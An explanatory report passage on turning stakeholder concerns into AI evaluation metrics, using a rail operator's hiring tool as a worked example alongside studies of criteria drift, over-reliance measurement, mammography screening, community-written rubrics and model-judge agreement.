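Sporsem and colleagues class the last of these findings as an unknown unknown because neither side was aware of how much the surveyors' work depended on changing circumstances, but *Unknown knowns* defines knowledge that people use without realising it as an unknown known. If the surveyors already have the knowledge, somebody can learn it by watching them, whereas watching will not reveal a regulation that nobody on the ship has heard of.

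The case also shows that indicators taken from software logs can be unreliable. DNV had added a chat function, partly to capture how surveyors solved problems. Surveyors used it for simple questions and phoned each other about difficult ones, because a call was quicker and caused fewer misunderstandings. Anyone judging their problems by the chat records would have thought the work was easy. The rail operator's override log could mislead in the same way. If recruiters discuss 40 doubtful rankings a month and settle 30 of them by phone without recording their doubts, an evaluator who reads the log will see only ten.

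Watching recruiters for a few days would probably reveal this. Sporsem and colleagues believe that similar observation at DNV could have saved developers many hours, but they did not measure the saving, and DNV helped fund the research. They also acknowledge that people may work differently when watched. A recruiter, for example, will probably read more applications than usual while an evaluator watches.

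Documents provide another check. Burnay (2016), in *Are Stakeholders the Only Source of Information for Requirements Engineers?*, gives the example of an account manager who says he has the right to see customers' data, when the company's privacy policy allows it only with his own manager's permission. He may sincerely believe this. An evaluator could compare recruiters' accounts with the operator's hiring policy, past complaints and records of when recruiters opened each application.

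### Criteria that change during grading

People who grade a language model's outputs may also be unable to state their standards in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied this with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task. For each criterion, it writes several possible automatic checks, which can be short programs or instructions for a model judge. The user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

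In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine industry practitioners needed criteria to grade model outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones based on what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Because their study was small and qualitative, it shows that drift happens but not how often or how much it changes scores. Later workshops by Nguyen and colleagues, which exposed gaps in a written definition, are consistent with this finding.

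People's criteria can drift as they grade outputs, which is a problem for anyone who settles on a rubric before seeing any. Suppose a recruiter grades 100 chatbot answers and fails 10 of the first 50. She then reads an answer that speculates about an applicant's health, decides that this is unacceptable, and fails 15 of the remaining 50. If five of the answers she passed earlier also speculated about health, the failure rate under her new standard is 30% in both halves, and the chatbot only seems to have got worse because her standard changed.

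The operator could instead use the first batch to find criteria. Recruiters, controllers and applicants would each grade some outputs and explain every failing grade. The evaluator would then write the rubric, finalize it, and have the graders apply it to a fresh set of outputs. Because example outputs give people something concrete to react to, they may be more useful for finding tacit knowledge than Sutcliffe and Sawyer's low rating of prototypes suggests.

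However, if all criteria are left open, graders may adapt their standards to what the model produces and come to accept a fault because it is common. A vendor would also have an interest in relaxing a criterion that its tool keeps failing. Criteria from the hazard analysis, such as evidence that an applicant can manage disruption, should therefore be set before anyone sees an output. Graders could add criteria during the first batch, but would need to give a written reason for weakening an existing one.

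### Workers as authors of the test

Shankar and colleagues' participants graded outputs with a tool's help. In the 2025 study *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues evaluated an AI assistant deployed in a factory and built its users' expertise into the benchmark itself. They found that this allowed a more nuanced assessment of the model, captured more accurately how well it worked in practice, and helped guide improvements to the system.

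A general benchmark would probably miss the complaint in the title, because an assistant can answer general questions correctly and still have no information about a particular job. But "more nuanced" is hard to turn into a number, and a richer assessment is worth the effort mainly if it changes what somebody does with the system.

The rail operator could test this on a small scale. Its evaluators might ask the chatbot whether an applicant has experience of disruption and mark the answer correct if it matches the application. A serving controller might want to ask whether the applicant was in charge during the disruption or following someone else's instructions. If the chatbot answers the evaluators' questions correctly but not the controller's, the operator can act on that result before it signs the contract.

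## Defining a concern precisely enough to measure it

A controller who asks whether an applicant was in charge during a disruption has given the evaluator a good test question. To turn it into a metric, the evaluator also has to decide what to count, in which situations, and what result would be bad enough to act on. Software engineers have two established methods for this, goal-question-metric and the fit criterion. In March 2026, Holmes and colleagues published another method, context specification, for organisations deciding whether to deploy an AI system.

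### Goals, questions and metrics

Victor Basili and his colleagues developed goal-question-metric (GQM) at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center for teams writing flight software. It addressed vague or missing objectives, which caused many software measurement programmes to fail, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*.

A team using GQM states a goal, asks questions whose answers would show whether it has met the goal, and only then chooses metrics. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026) gives the example of a team that wants to release software more reliably. The team asks how often a release degrades the service and how quickly the team can recover from a failed release, so it measures the share of releases that fail and the average time to restore service. The team's tools may also count lines of code, but counting them wouldn't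 help answer either question.

*GQM+Strategies* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) gives a template for the goal with five parts: object, purpose, focus, viewpoint and context. The rail operator's goal might be to evaluate (purpose) tool-assisted shortlisting (object) for over-reliance (focus), from the point of view of hiring managers (viewpoint), in a company recruiting across 20 regions under time pressure (context).

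The viewpoint matters most for an evaluator with many stakeholders. Hiring managers want to know how many of the tool's mistakes recruiters let through. A rejected applicant is more likely to ask whether anyone read the application, so the metric would be the share of rejected applications that a recruiter opened. The evaluator could therefore fill in the template once for each important cell of the ethical matrix.

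GQM does not supply the goals. In Queen Mary's description, managers set them, so London's ambulance managers could have followed the method correctly without consulting any crews. Basili and colleagues point out that the basic method also does not connect a measurement goal to the organisation's wider aims. Their extension records those aims, the strategy for achieving them and the assumptions behind the strategy. The rail operator's aim might be to fill vacancies faster and its strategy to shortlist with the tool, on the assumption that recruiters will catch the tool's mistakes. Measuring recruiters' over-reliance on the tool tests that assumption.

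A team can follow every step and still choose a metric that does not measure its construct. Briand, Morasca and Basili therefore proposed defining measures by the mathematical properties they should have. A sensible property for a measure of over-reliance is that it does not rise merely because recruiters get worse at judging applications on their own. The share of wrong rankings that recruiters accept lacks this property, because it also counts mistakes they would have made without the rankings.

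### A test for each requirement

The requirements consultants Suzanne and James Robertson give each requirement a fit criterion, a measurement that lets people check, without relying on opinion, whether a solution meets the requirement (Robertson and Robertson, 2009, *Atomic Requirements*). O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter from their book, uses the example of a rope "of a suitable size", which can't be tested until the size is specified, for example as 2 centimetres thick and 2 metres long.

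A rope of exactly that size could still be too weak for its purpose. The Robertsons therefore put the fit criterion on a card with other information, including the requirement in a stakeholder's terms, the reason for it, who raised it and what it conflicts with. The card also has two scores from 1 to 5, one for the benefit of meeting the requirement and one for the damage if nobody can. For the hiring tool, part of a card might read:

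- **Description:** Recruiters should judge applications for themselves instead of leaning on the tool.
- **Rationale:** A recruiter who follows a wrong ranking may shortlist somebody who cannot manage disruption.
- **Originator:** A hiring manager.
- **Fit criterion:** On applications that the tool ranks wrongly, recruiters using it make mistakes at a rate no more than 10 percentage points higher than recruiters without it.
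- **Conflicts:** Recruiters must finish each shortlist in one morning.

The description can still be useful once the criterion exists. In RE Magazine's *Sharing my doubts on acceptance criteria*, one contributor found that losing the link between the two makes it much harder to involve business experts when something changes, because the description is the part they recognise. For example, a hiring manager may not see her own worry in a criterion of "10 percentage points".

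In the Robertsons' library example, the software must identify all of a borrower's outstanding books because the librarian needs to know which loans are overdue. The criterion defines an outstanding loan as one that expires today or earlier. Because this definition is in writing, a borrower with six hours left to return a book can see it and might object. But the criterion defines only that term, so a tester would still have to decide how many borrowers' records to check and whether one missed book in 1,000 counts as a failure.

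### Concerns, constructs and indicators

Context specification produces a Context Brief, a document that links each concern to a construct and each construct to candidate indicators. The brief also describes the workflow, its constraints and what is still unknown. For the hiring tool, one unknown is whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before or after the application.

Its most useful addition is what Holmes and colleagues call a linking mechanism, a plausible path from the system's behaviour to an outcome. The tool influences recruiters through its scores and through the order in which it shows them applications. Under time pressure, recruiters may take the top few by default, and in the hypothetical case this is already becoming the norm. Each step gives an evaluator something to observe, such as the order in which recruiters open applications or how their decisions change on busy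 days. Without such a path, an evaluator might blame the model for a problem caused by the workload.

Holmes and colleagues want three groups to inform the process: those who shape the decision to deploy, those who will use the evaluation's findings or be affected by them, and those who could gain or lose from the choice of criteria. This approach gives applicants a clearer role than GQM does.

The process deliberately stops before producing the final metrics. The published example names its four constructs but does not define them, so it does not demonstrate the hardest step. There is also no evidence yet that using a Context Brief leads to better metrics. Industry has used GQM for decades, but that is only weak evidence that it does.

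The rail operator can combine the three methods, using a Context Brief to help decide what to observe, the GQM template to specify whose question it is answering, and a fit criterion to commit to a test.

### Over-reliance as a number

The following calculation uses invented figures for illustration. The construct is the one defined earlier, in which a recruiter accepts a wrong ranking that their own reading of the application would have corrected.

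Experienced controllers read 400 old applications without seeing any rankings and decide who deserves an interview. The evaluator picks 40 on which they clearly agree and deliberately misranks them, placing 20 weak applicants near the top and 20 strong ones near the bottom. Since the applications are old, no current applicant loses a job because of the test. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) proposes planted errors of this kind as one way to measure reliance on language models.

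Each of the 20 regions sends one recruiter, and the evaluator randomly assigns ten to work with the tool and ten without it. Each recruiter gets 40 applications, so each group covers all 400. Four of each recruiter's applications contain planted errors, and recruiters get the usual amount of time. If a recruiter never opens an application because of its low rank, the evaluator counts that as accepting the ranking.

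Recruiters with the tool accept 26 of the 40 wrong rankings, or 65%. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, and a 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%. Recruiters without the tool misjudge 10 of the same 40 applications, or 25%. The metric is the difference:

65% − 25% = 40 percentage points

So for every 100 wrong rankings, the tool leads to about 40 additional mistakes. This difference is less certain than either rate, with an interval of roughly 18 to 57 percentage points if the decisions are independent. The decisions probably aren't independent, since one recruiter may accept everything and another almost nothing, so the real uncertainty is greater.

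The group without the tool is essential. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise states that researchers must compare assisted decisions with decisions people make uninfluenced. But researchers disagree about what to calculate from the comparison. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of reliance. Ten experiments counted any wrong advice that people followed, and another ten looked at whether people abandoned a correct judgement of their own. The rail figures give three different results:

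| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings accepted ÷ all wrong rankings | 26/40 = 65% | All mistakes, including those recruiters would make anyway |
| Additional mistakes ÷ all wrong rankings | 16/40 = 40 points | Mistakes that the tool adds |
| Additional mistakes ÷ applications that recruiters judge correctly without the tool | 16/30 = 53% | How often the tool overturns a correct judgement |

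The last calculation is a simplified version of one in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which calculates the value for each case and then averages the results. All three calculations are legitimate, so anyone who reports one should also give the two underlying rates.

The 40 points are a net figure. A strange ranking might make some recruiters read more carefully and avoid a mistake they would otherwise have made. The figure subtracts these avoided mistakes from the mistakes the tool caused, so the tool may have caused more than 16.

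To see this directly, the evaluator could ask each recruiter to decide alone, then show the ranking and record any change of mind. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this method. It has a serious drawback for the rail operator, because the concern is that recruiters don't read every application, and this method makes them do so before they see its rank. Using separate groups of recruiters is closer to the real work.

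### What the 40 points leave out

The hiring manager also worried that recruiters were losing their skills, which the 40 points do not measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the closest real evidence of such a loss, a study of colonoscopy. Nineteen experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures they performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop, and three months is too short to show whether a loss lasts.

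Skill loss could even make the over-reliance metric look better. Suppose the operator repeats its test after three years. Recruiters with the tool still misjudge 65% of the applications with planted errors, but recruiters without it now misjudge 45% instead of 25%. The difference has halved to 20 points only because recruiters have become worse at working alone. The operator should therefore track the unassisted error rate separately, using applications of similar difficulty each time.

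The metric also misses most of the chatbot's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures based on whether people accept or reject advice work poorly for conversations, in which a model can influence how people frame a problem without recommending anything. If the chatbot describes an applicant as "steady but unambitious", a hiring manager may repeat the phrase in a meeting without having accepted a ranking. An evaluator could give two panels the same applications, include the chatbot's summaries for only one panel, and compare the reasons the panels give for their choices.

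The 40-point difference also doesn't show whether the tool does more harm than good, because it covers only the applications that the tool ranks wrongly. Suppose recruiters misjudge 90 of the other 360 applications without the tool and 36 with it. The tool then prevents 54 mistakes there and adds 16 among the planted errors. This comparison depends on the evaluator's choice to make one ranking in ten wrong, so the operator needs the tool's real error rate to estimate the effect in practice. Whether the benefits justify the additional mistakes is a separate decision.

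Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. After ten correct suggestions to build confidence, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Errors were far more common than in systems used in clinics, and people may behave differently when errors are rarer. The experiment also compared only right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. But the gap between the groups is a good reason to test the operator's own recruiters. Published rates are a poor substitute because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

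### Reading outputs and watching people

The over-reliance test needs recruiters, which makes it slower and more expensive than running the tool by itself. Holmes and colleagues recommend noting for each indicator whether an evaluator can get it from the system's outputs or has to observe people using the system. For the operator's concerns, the division might look like this:

| Concern | What the outputs can show | What requires observation |
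|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Share of chatbot answers that contain invented facts | Minutes per shortlist, including time spent checking and correcting |
| Over-reliance | How often the tool ranks applicants wrongly | How many of those rankings recruiters accept, compared with their mistakes without the tool |
| Liability | Whether the tool gives reasons that a recruiter could cite later | Whom managers blame for a bad hire |
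| Who gains and who takes on risk | Differences in rank between groups of equally qualified applicants | Who gets hired, who abandons the form and who ends up with extra work |

When a construct doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour, evaluators can measure it from outputs alone. For example, if the chatbot must never speculate about an applicant's health, graders can check thousands of answers without involving a recruiter. Evaluators can also use outputs to rule out a tool early, since one that ranks half the applicants wrongly isn't worth a trial with staff.

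Observed behaviour can be hard to interpret. In Fuletra and You (2026), *How AI evaluation works in practice*, organisations using AI in health, justice and public services said they learned a lot when users hesitated, corrected the system or found a way around it. One of them, Intelehealth, treats how much doctors edit or override its AI's recommendations as a sign of the model's quality. But a user may give up because of a bad answer, a confusing screen or a service they did not expect. If recruiters abandon the chatbot, an evaluator should ask them why before counting this as a failure of the model.

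Some outcomes take too long to appear. The organisations that Fuletra and You interviewed use earlier signs instead, such as whether patients take their medication. The rail operator cannot wait for an accident to find out whether it has hired unsafe controllers, but it could score recruits on how they handle simulated disruption after six months. The scores are useful only if they predict performance on duty, which the operator would need to check.

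### Missed cancers, false alarms and workload

A large Swedish trial shows how useful well-defined indicators can be. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

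Each of the obvious concerns had at least one indicator. The workload figure comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| Concern | Indicator | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Missed cancers | Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
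| Radiologists' workload | Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. It is an imperfect indicator of a missed cancer because some tumours may have grown since the mammogram. But random assignment should make such tumours about equally common in both groups, so the comparison is still fair.

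These numbers compare radiologists using the AI system with radiologists working as usual, so they don't measure the system alone. The interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined in December 2022, though an interim analysis had already reported detection and workload. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure two other concerns, deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

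The rail operator could copy the control group, but it has no equivalent of an interval cancer for the people it rejects. When screening misses a woman's cancer, she will probably see a doctor later, and the researchers can count her case. But if the tool ranks a strong applicant too low, that person goes to work elsewhere and the operator never learns of the mistake. If the operator judged the tool only by how well new recruits perform, it would miss all such errors. One solution is to plant errors, so that the evaluator knows in advance which rejections are wrong.

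### Criteria written by affected people

Specialists chose the indicators in most of these examples. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tested whether people without AI training could write their own. They recruited 18 people, 12 of whom had had a loan approved, and showed them a model that rates applicants' credit as good or bad. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants explained in their own words what fairness meant to them, learned about eight existing fairness metrics, and then used a prototype tool to turn their ideas into criteria it could calculate. When participants could not express an idea with the tool, the researchers helped formulate it and wrote the code during the session.

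The participants produced 47 criteria:

- 15 applied an existing metric directly.
- 8 combined several existing metrics.
- 6 were new measures of the model's outcomes.
- 18 concerned procedure, meaning how the model reached its decisions.

Of the criteria, 29 were about outcomes, but 12 of the 18 people wrote at least one about procedure. One participant said the model must not use gender, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant has a telephone. Another allowed gender and age as inputs as long as they had no effect, and required credit history to count for more than anything else.

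Participants also wanted to protect people whom a standard audit would overlook. Of the 15 criteria that applied an existing metric, only two concerned legally protected characteristics, one age and the other gender. Another required the model to identify good credit equally often among unskilled workers and everyone else. Of these three criteria, a bias audit limited to race, ethnicity and sex would have tested only the one on gender.

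The set-up may explain some of this. The prototype had a separate module for procedural rules, which could have prompted people to write them. The researchers also explained existing metrics before participants wrote any criteria, although pilot feedback suggested this did not influence them. The study involved 18 people discussing credit, so the proportions may not hold for hiring. It still shows that people can do this work with help, and that many of them care about more than who gets approved.

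An evaluator has to test procedural criteria differently, because a rule against using a piece of information is either met or not, and there is no rate to estimate. Luo and colleagues could check such rules easily because their model was simple enough to show the weight of every input. The rail operator's vendor may not reveal those weights, but the evaluator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in, say, a career gap and see whether the rank changes. This would also catch a problem that might remain after deleting a field, since a tool with no information about disability can still penalise disabled applicants for career gaps.

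### Setting the pass mark

Every criterion needs a threshold for passing. Luo and colleagues note that fairness thresholds have no unified standard. A common practice is to accept a model if one group's rate of favourable decisions is at least 0.8 times another's, but this threshold can be a poor fit for a small recruitment round. If the operator shortlists 10% of applicants without a disability, it would have to shortlist at least 8% of disabled applicants. With 50 disabled applicants, that is four people, so a single additional rejection would turn a pass into a fail.

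The mammography trial shows a more careful approach. Its protocol set a margin of 20%, which required the researchers to rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 1.2 times the rate under standard screening. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end was below 1.2, but it would have failed with a margin of 10%. The confidence interval also included 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

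The rail operator can set its threshold in a similar way:

1. Measure how often recruiters make mistakes without the tool.
2. Decide how large an increase would be unacceptable, and express it in numbers of people. If the tool wrongly ranks 100 applicants a year, a limit of 10 points allows 10 additional mistakes.
3. Require the whole interval, and not just the estimate, to fall below the limit.
4. Decide what happens if the tool fails.
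5. Write all this down before anybody sees a result.

The illustrative result of 40 points fails a 10-point limit, since even the low end of its interval is 18. But with only 40 planted errors, the tool could pass only if it reduced mistakes. If both groups misjudged 25% of the applications, the interval would still reach 19 points, and the evaluator would need about 145 planted errors to bring it down to 10. A strict limit therefore requires a larger test, and an operator that cannot run one should admit that it cannot show the tool meets the limit.

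Thresholds of zero have a similar problem, because no sample can prove that failures never happen. If none of 300 chatbot answers speculates about an applicant's health, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A threshold of zero can still serve as a rule about what to do after a single failure.

A metric can also have more than one cut-off. In Luo and colleagues' study, where most thresholds allowed a deviation of 0 to 20% from perfect fairness, sixteen participants used one fixed limit for each criterion, but two preferred several levels for different situations. The rail operator might approve the tool below 10 points, restrict it to a supervised pilot between 10 and 25, and reject it above 25.

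The people who would bear any additional harm should help decide how much is acceptable, because statistics cannot determine that. The evaluator should work out what each possible limit would mean in practice. Different mistakes can harm different people. Suppose the 26 wrong rankings that recruiters accepted include 8 weak applicants ranked near the top and 18 strong ones ranked near the bottom. The weak applicants could endanger passengers and track workers if later interviews don't screen them out, so controllers and safety staff should help set the limit on those mistakes. The strong applicants lose a fair chance at a job, so applicants should help set the limit on mistakes of that kind. A single limit on all mistakes would let the operator offset one group's losses against the other's.

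An accountable executive should approve the final thresholds and record who proposed them. The vendor can provide evidence of what is technically achievable but shouldn't have a vote, because it gets paid if the tool passes. Managers who have already promised faster hiring have a similar conflict of interest, which is another reason to set the limits before the test. If the limits are still open when the result comes in at 40 points, someone will probably argue for a limit of 45.

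## Testing whether the metric captures the concern

Agreeing on a pass mark in advance stops managers from changing it later, but it doesn't help if the metric measures the wrong thing. For example, the rail operator's over-reliance test uses only applications on which the experienced controllers clearly agreed. But recruiters may rely on the tool most when an applicant is borderline, so the tool could pass even if the hiring manager was right to worry.

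### Three kinds of validity

Nguyen and colleagues use three kinds of validity from social science to examine a definition. The same three kinds apply to a finished metric.

| Kind | Question | Test | What the test might reveal at the rail operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look reasonable? | Show people the definition and some scored cases, and ask what seems wrong | A recruiter objects that the test counts applications she had no time to open as over-reliance |
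| Content validity | Does it cover the most important aspects of the concept, and nothing else? | Collect people's own examples before they see the definition, then compare the two | Recruiters describe relying on the tool for borderline applicants, whom the test leaves out |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the results? | Ask those affected what they would do differently, then check in a pilot | Recruiters would override some rankings just to look independent |

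Face validity is the easiest to test and gives the weakest evidence. People tended to say that a finished definition looked reasonable when Nguyen and colleagues showed it to them, so the researchers advise asking explicitly what is missing or unclear.

Counting items can make content validity look better than it is. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. It has 128 questions about Colombia, but 117 of them ask for the founding date of a municipality, and the researchers traced those to a single contributor. A count by country would suggest that the benchmark covers Colombia well. The rail operator could make the same mistake with 50 questions about disruption that all concern signal failures.

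Consequential validity is easy to forget when a language model does the scoring. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) says that users of model judges typically check them by comparing their scores with a reference, which covers only one aspect of validity. The paper's checklist also covers whose values the criteria embed, what harm incorrect results could cause, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all.

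The over-reliance metric could do harm if managers used it to rank recruiters. In the illustrative test, recruiters with the tool accepted 65% of wrong rankings. A recruiter who tossed a coin to decide whether to override each ranking would accept about 50% of the wrong ones. This would look like an improvement, even though the recruiter would also reject about half of the correct rankings.

### Is the definition wrong, or the instrument?

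When someone objects to a score, the evaluator needs to know whether the dispute is about what the concept means or about whether the instrument measures it. Nguyen and colleagues call these *conceptual* and *operational* debates. Suppose a recruiter says, "That wasn't over-reliance." The definition may be too broad and need revising, or the software may have logged a decision the recruiter never made, so the logging needs fixing.

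A study of classroom talk contains both kinds of objection. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to label what students said in an eighth-grade maths class in the United States, with labels such as "claim", "question" and "off-task". To check the model, current and former educators had labelled 41,196 utterances from other classes by hand.

The researchers compared the two sets of labels using the F1 score, which is 1 when they match perfectly. It combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the experts also applied) with recall (the share of the experts' labels that the model also applied). After they revised the definitions and corrected inconsistent human labels, the scores for the seven most common labels ranged from 0.47 for disagreement to 0.95 for questions.

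One of the researchers then showed labelled excerpts to four students who had taken part in the conversations. The students accepted most of the labels but disputed some:

- Diego had counted aloud, "Sixty. Seventy," and the model labelled this a claim. He replied that a claim means saying "that's the answer". The written scheme already made this distinction, so the fault was in the instrument.
- Diego had also said that he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason". The model labelled this as both a claim and a disagreement. He said it was a guess, and the scheme had no label for guesses.
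- Ximena, while working on a problem, had said that maths made her angry. The model labelled this off-task. She objected that she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way".

The last two objections concern the definitions. The educators were unlikely to raise them because their job was to apply the scheme. Even a perfect F1 score would only have shown that the model reproduced the scheme, including its gaps.

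Four students in one classroom are too few to show how common such gaps are. Students may also misremember what they meant, and they have a reason to dispute an "off-task" label that a teacher might see. But Diego's guess shows that a category is missing, whatever his motives.

The researchers also observed Carlos, who rarely spoke but worked diligently on his own. Any measure based on speech would make him look disengaged. If a teacher acted on the measure, it would have poor consequential validity even if every label was correct.

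### What 23 people did with a definition

Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on the definition, starting with one that Emily Corvi and colleagues had written for "erasure". Roughly, erasure is speech that treats people as more alike than they are, in a way that disempowers a group and entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. The definition comes with 12 patterns. Six play down differences between groups, for instance by denying that one of them has suffered. The other six include confusing one group with another, denying that a group exists and excluding it.

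The six workshops took place in New York, and each lasted two hours. Participants first saw a few examples of erasure that did not use the term, and described similar experiences of their own. They then heard the term, defined it themselves and wrote more examples. Next they sorted a list of statements into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. They saw the existing definition and its patterns only after this sorting. Finally, they discussed longer scenarios involving AI systems.

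This order matters because people who have already read a definition may repeat it. Before seeing it, participants described erasure as something that happens to groups and reinforces their disadvantage, much as Corvi and colleagues had. Many of their examples matched the patterns. One participant, for example, had said they were Taiwanese and been told they were Chinese. Nobody gave an example of some patterns, such as threatening to exclude a group, but participants accepted these when they saw them. Their unprompted examples are better evidence for the definition than their later acceptance of these patterns.

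Participants disputed three boundaries:

- **Whether anyone can erase a dominant group.** Many labelled "No straight people are allowed here" harmful but not erasure.
- **Whether the speaker matters.** One participant wanted to hold ChatGPT and Google to a stricter standard than a friend, because their answers represent a company.
- **When exclusion becomes erasure.** Participants did not object to limiting an event to women on these grounds. They did object when the announcement added that trans women should make their own spaces.

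Participants also described harms that the definition missed or covered poorly. One was leaving out information so that a single account becomes the accepted story. Another was failing to credit a culture for its work, such as selling mahjong as an original creation. Some participants included dismissive labels such as "anti-vaxxer", but these describe political positions, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether they belong.

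The gap that mattered most for measurement concerned patterns across many outputs. In one scenario, an AI system kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples. A participant said this would be erasure if the system still did so after 100 prompts. A judge that scores one story at a time cannot detect this pattern, however accurate it is. Similarly, the rail operator could not tell from one applicant's low rank whether the tool penalises career gaps.

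The participants leaned liberal, and 17 of the 23 were aged 25 to 34. Since people's views of erasure depend partly on their politics, another group might count different things as erasure. Nguyen and colleagues also did not build an instrument, so their study cannot show whether a better definition leads to better measurements.

### Rubrics from people who know the object

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, did build and test instruments. They worked with three communities on two objects each:

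- Ten blind and low-vision people in the UK discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
- Nine people from Tamil Nadu, in southern India, discussed the mridangam, a drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game.
- Eight people from Kerala, also in southern India, discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat.

In online workshops, participants looked at images of each object, or heard descriptions of them, and said whether the public should see them. They then listed what a good depiction needs. The researchers used these responses to write a rubric of roughly five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object. An image had to meet every criterion to count as culturally appropriate.

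The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubrics differed from the communities' in three ways:

- **Errors.** GPT-4o required a braille notetaker to have a screen, which is inaccessible to a blind user. It also wanted a red band on the guide cane, although red tape often signals that the user is deafblind.
- **Vagueness.** It asked for "rows of raised dots". The community rubric specified cells of three or four rows and two columns, because other arrangements are unreadable.
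- **Omissions.** It left out the black circular membrane on the mridangam's drumheads, which is necessary for the drum's tone.

GPT-4o did much better on the Kasavu saree, where the two rubrics largely overlapped. A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors about the other objects too. But participants also contributed preferences. Blind participants, for example, preferred images of notetakers with a braille keyboard. Real notetakers have either a braille or a standard keyboard, so an accurate description of the device wouldn't reveal this preference.

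#### How well a model applied the rubrics

Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the community rubrics to 300 AI-generated images, 50 of each object. The researcher who had led work on each object's rubric also labelled the images of that object. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often a judge that failed every image would have agreed with the researcher.

| Object | Researcher passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Agreement if the judge failed everything |
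|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 78% to 88% of the time, but most of the images were bad, so for five of the six objects, failing every image would have matched the researcher at least as often. GPT-4o was also too lenient on five of the six objects.

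Results for individual criteria varied far more. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 98% of images about whether a cane had white sections, but on only 39% about whether braille was valid. Agreement was below 50% for a tenth of the 48 criteria. Many of the criteria it applied badly were highly important to participants.

Even a high agreement rate on one criterion can be misleading. One pallanguzhi criterion was that the pits in the board must be big enough to hold several tokens. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 84% of the 50 images, but only because it passed all of them, including the eight that the researcher failed.

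The rubrics caused some of the trouble. A second researcher, who had not met the participants, labelled the same images and agreed with the first on 88% to 100% for five objects. For the guide cane they agreed on only 64%, and GPT-4o agreed with the first researcher more often than that. For example, the second researcher read "sections that are a white color" as requiring at least two white sections. A clearer sentence would fix that. It is harder to specify how much embellishment on a saree is too "heavy", which the rubric's author knew from listening to participants. Examples of borderline cases would help both people and models.

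GPT-4o is now an old model, and Johnson and colleagues did not try to optimise it as a judge. Current models may read braille in images much better. An evaluator would still have to check them one criterion at a time, because the worst failures did not show in the overall figures.

### HealthBench, the large-scale case

The biggest test of expert-written rubrics is HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI published in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* puts the total at 48,000 criteria, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding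 of context and following instructions. GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion.

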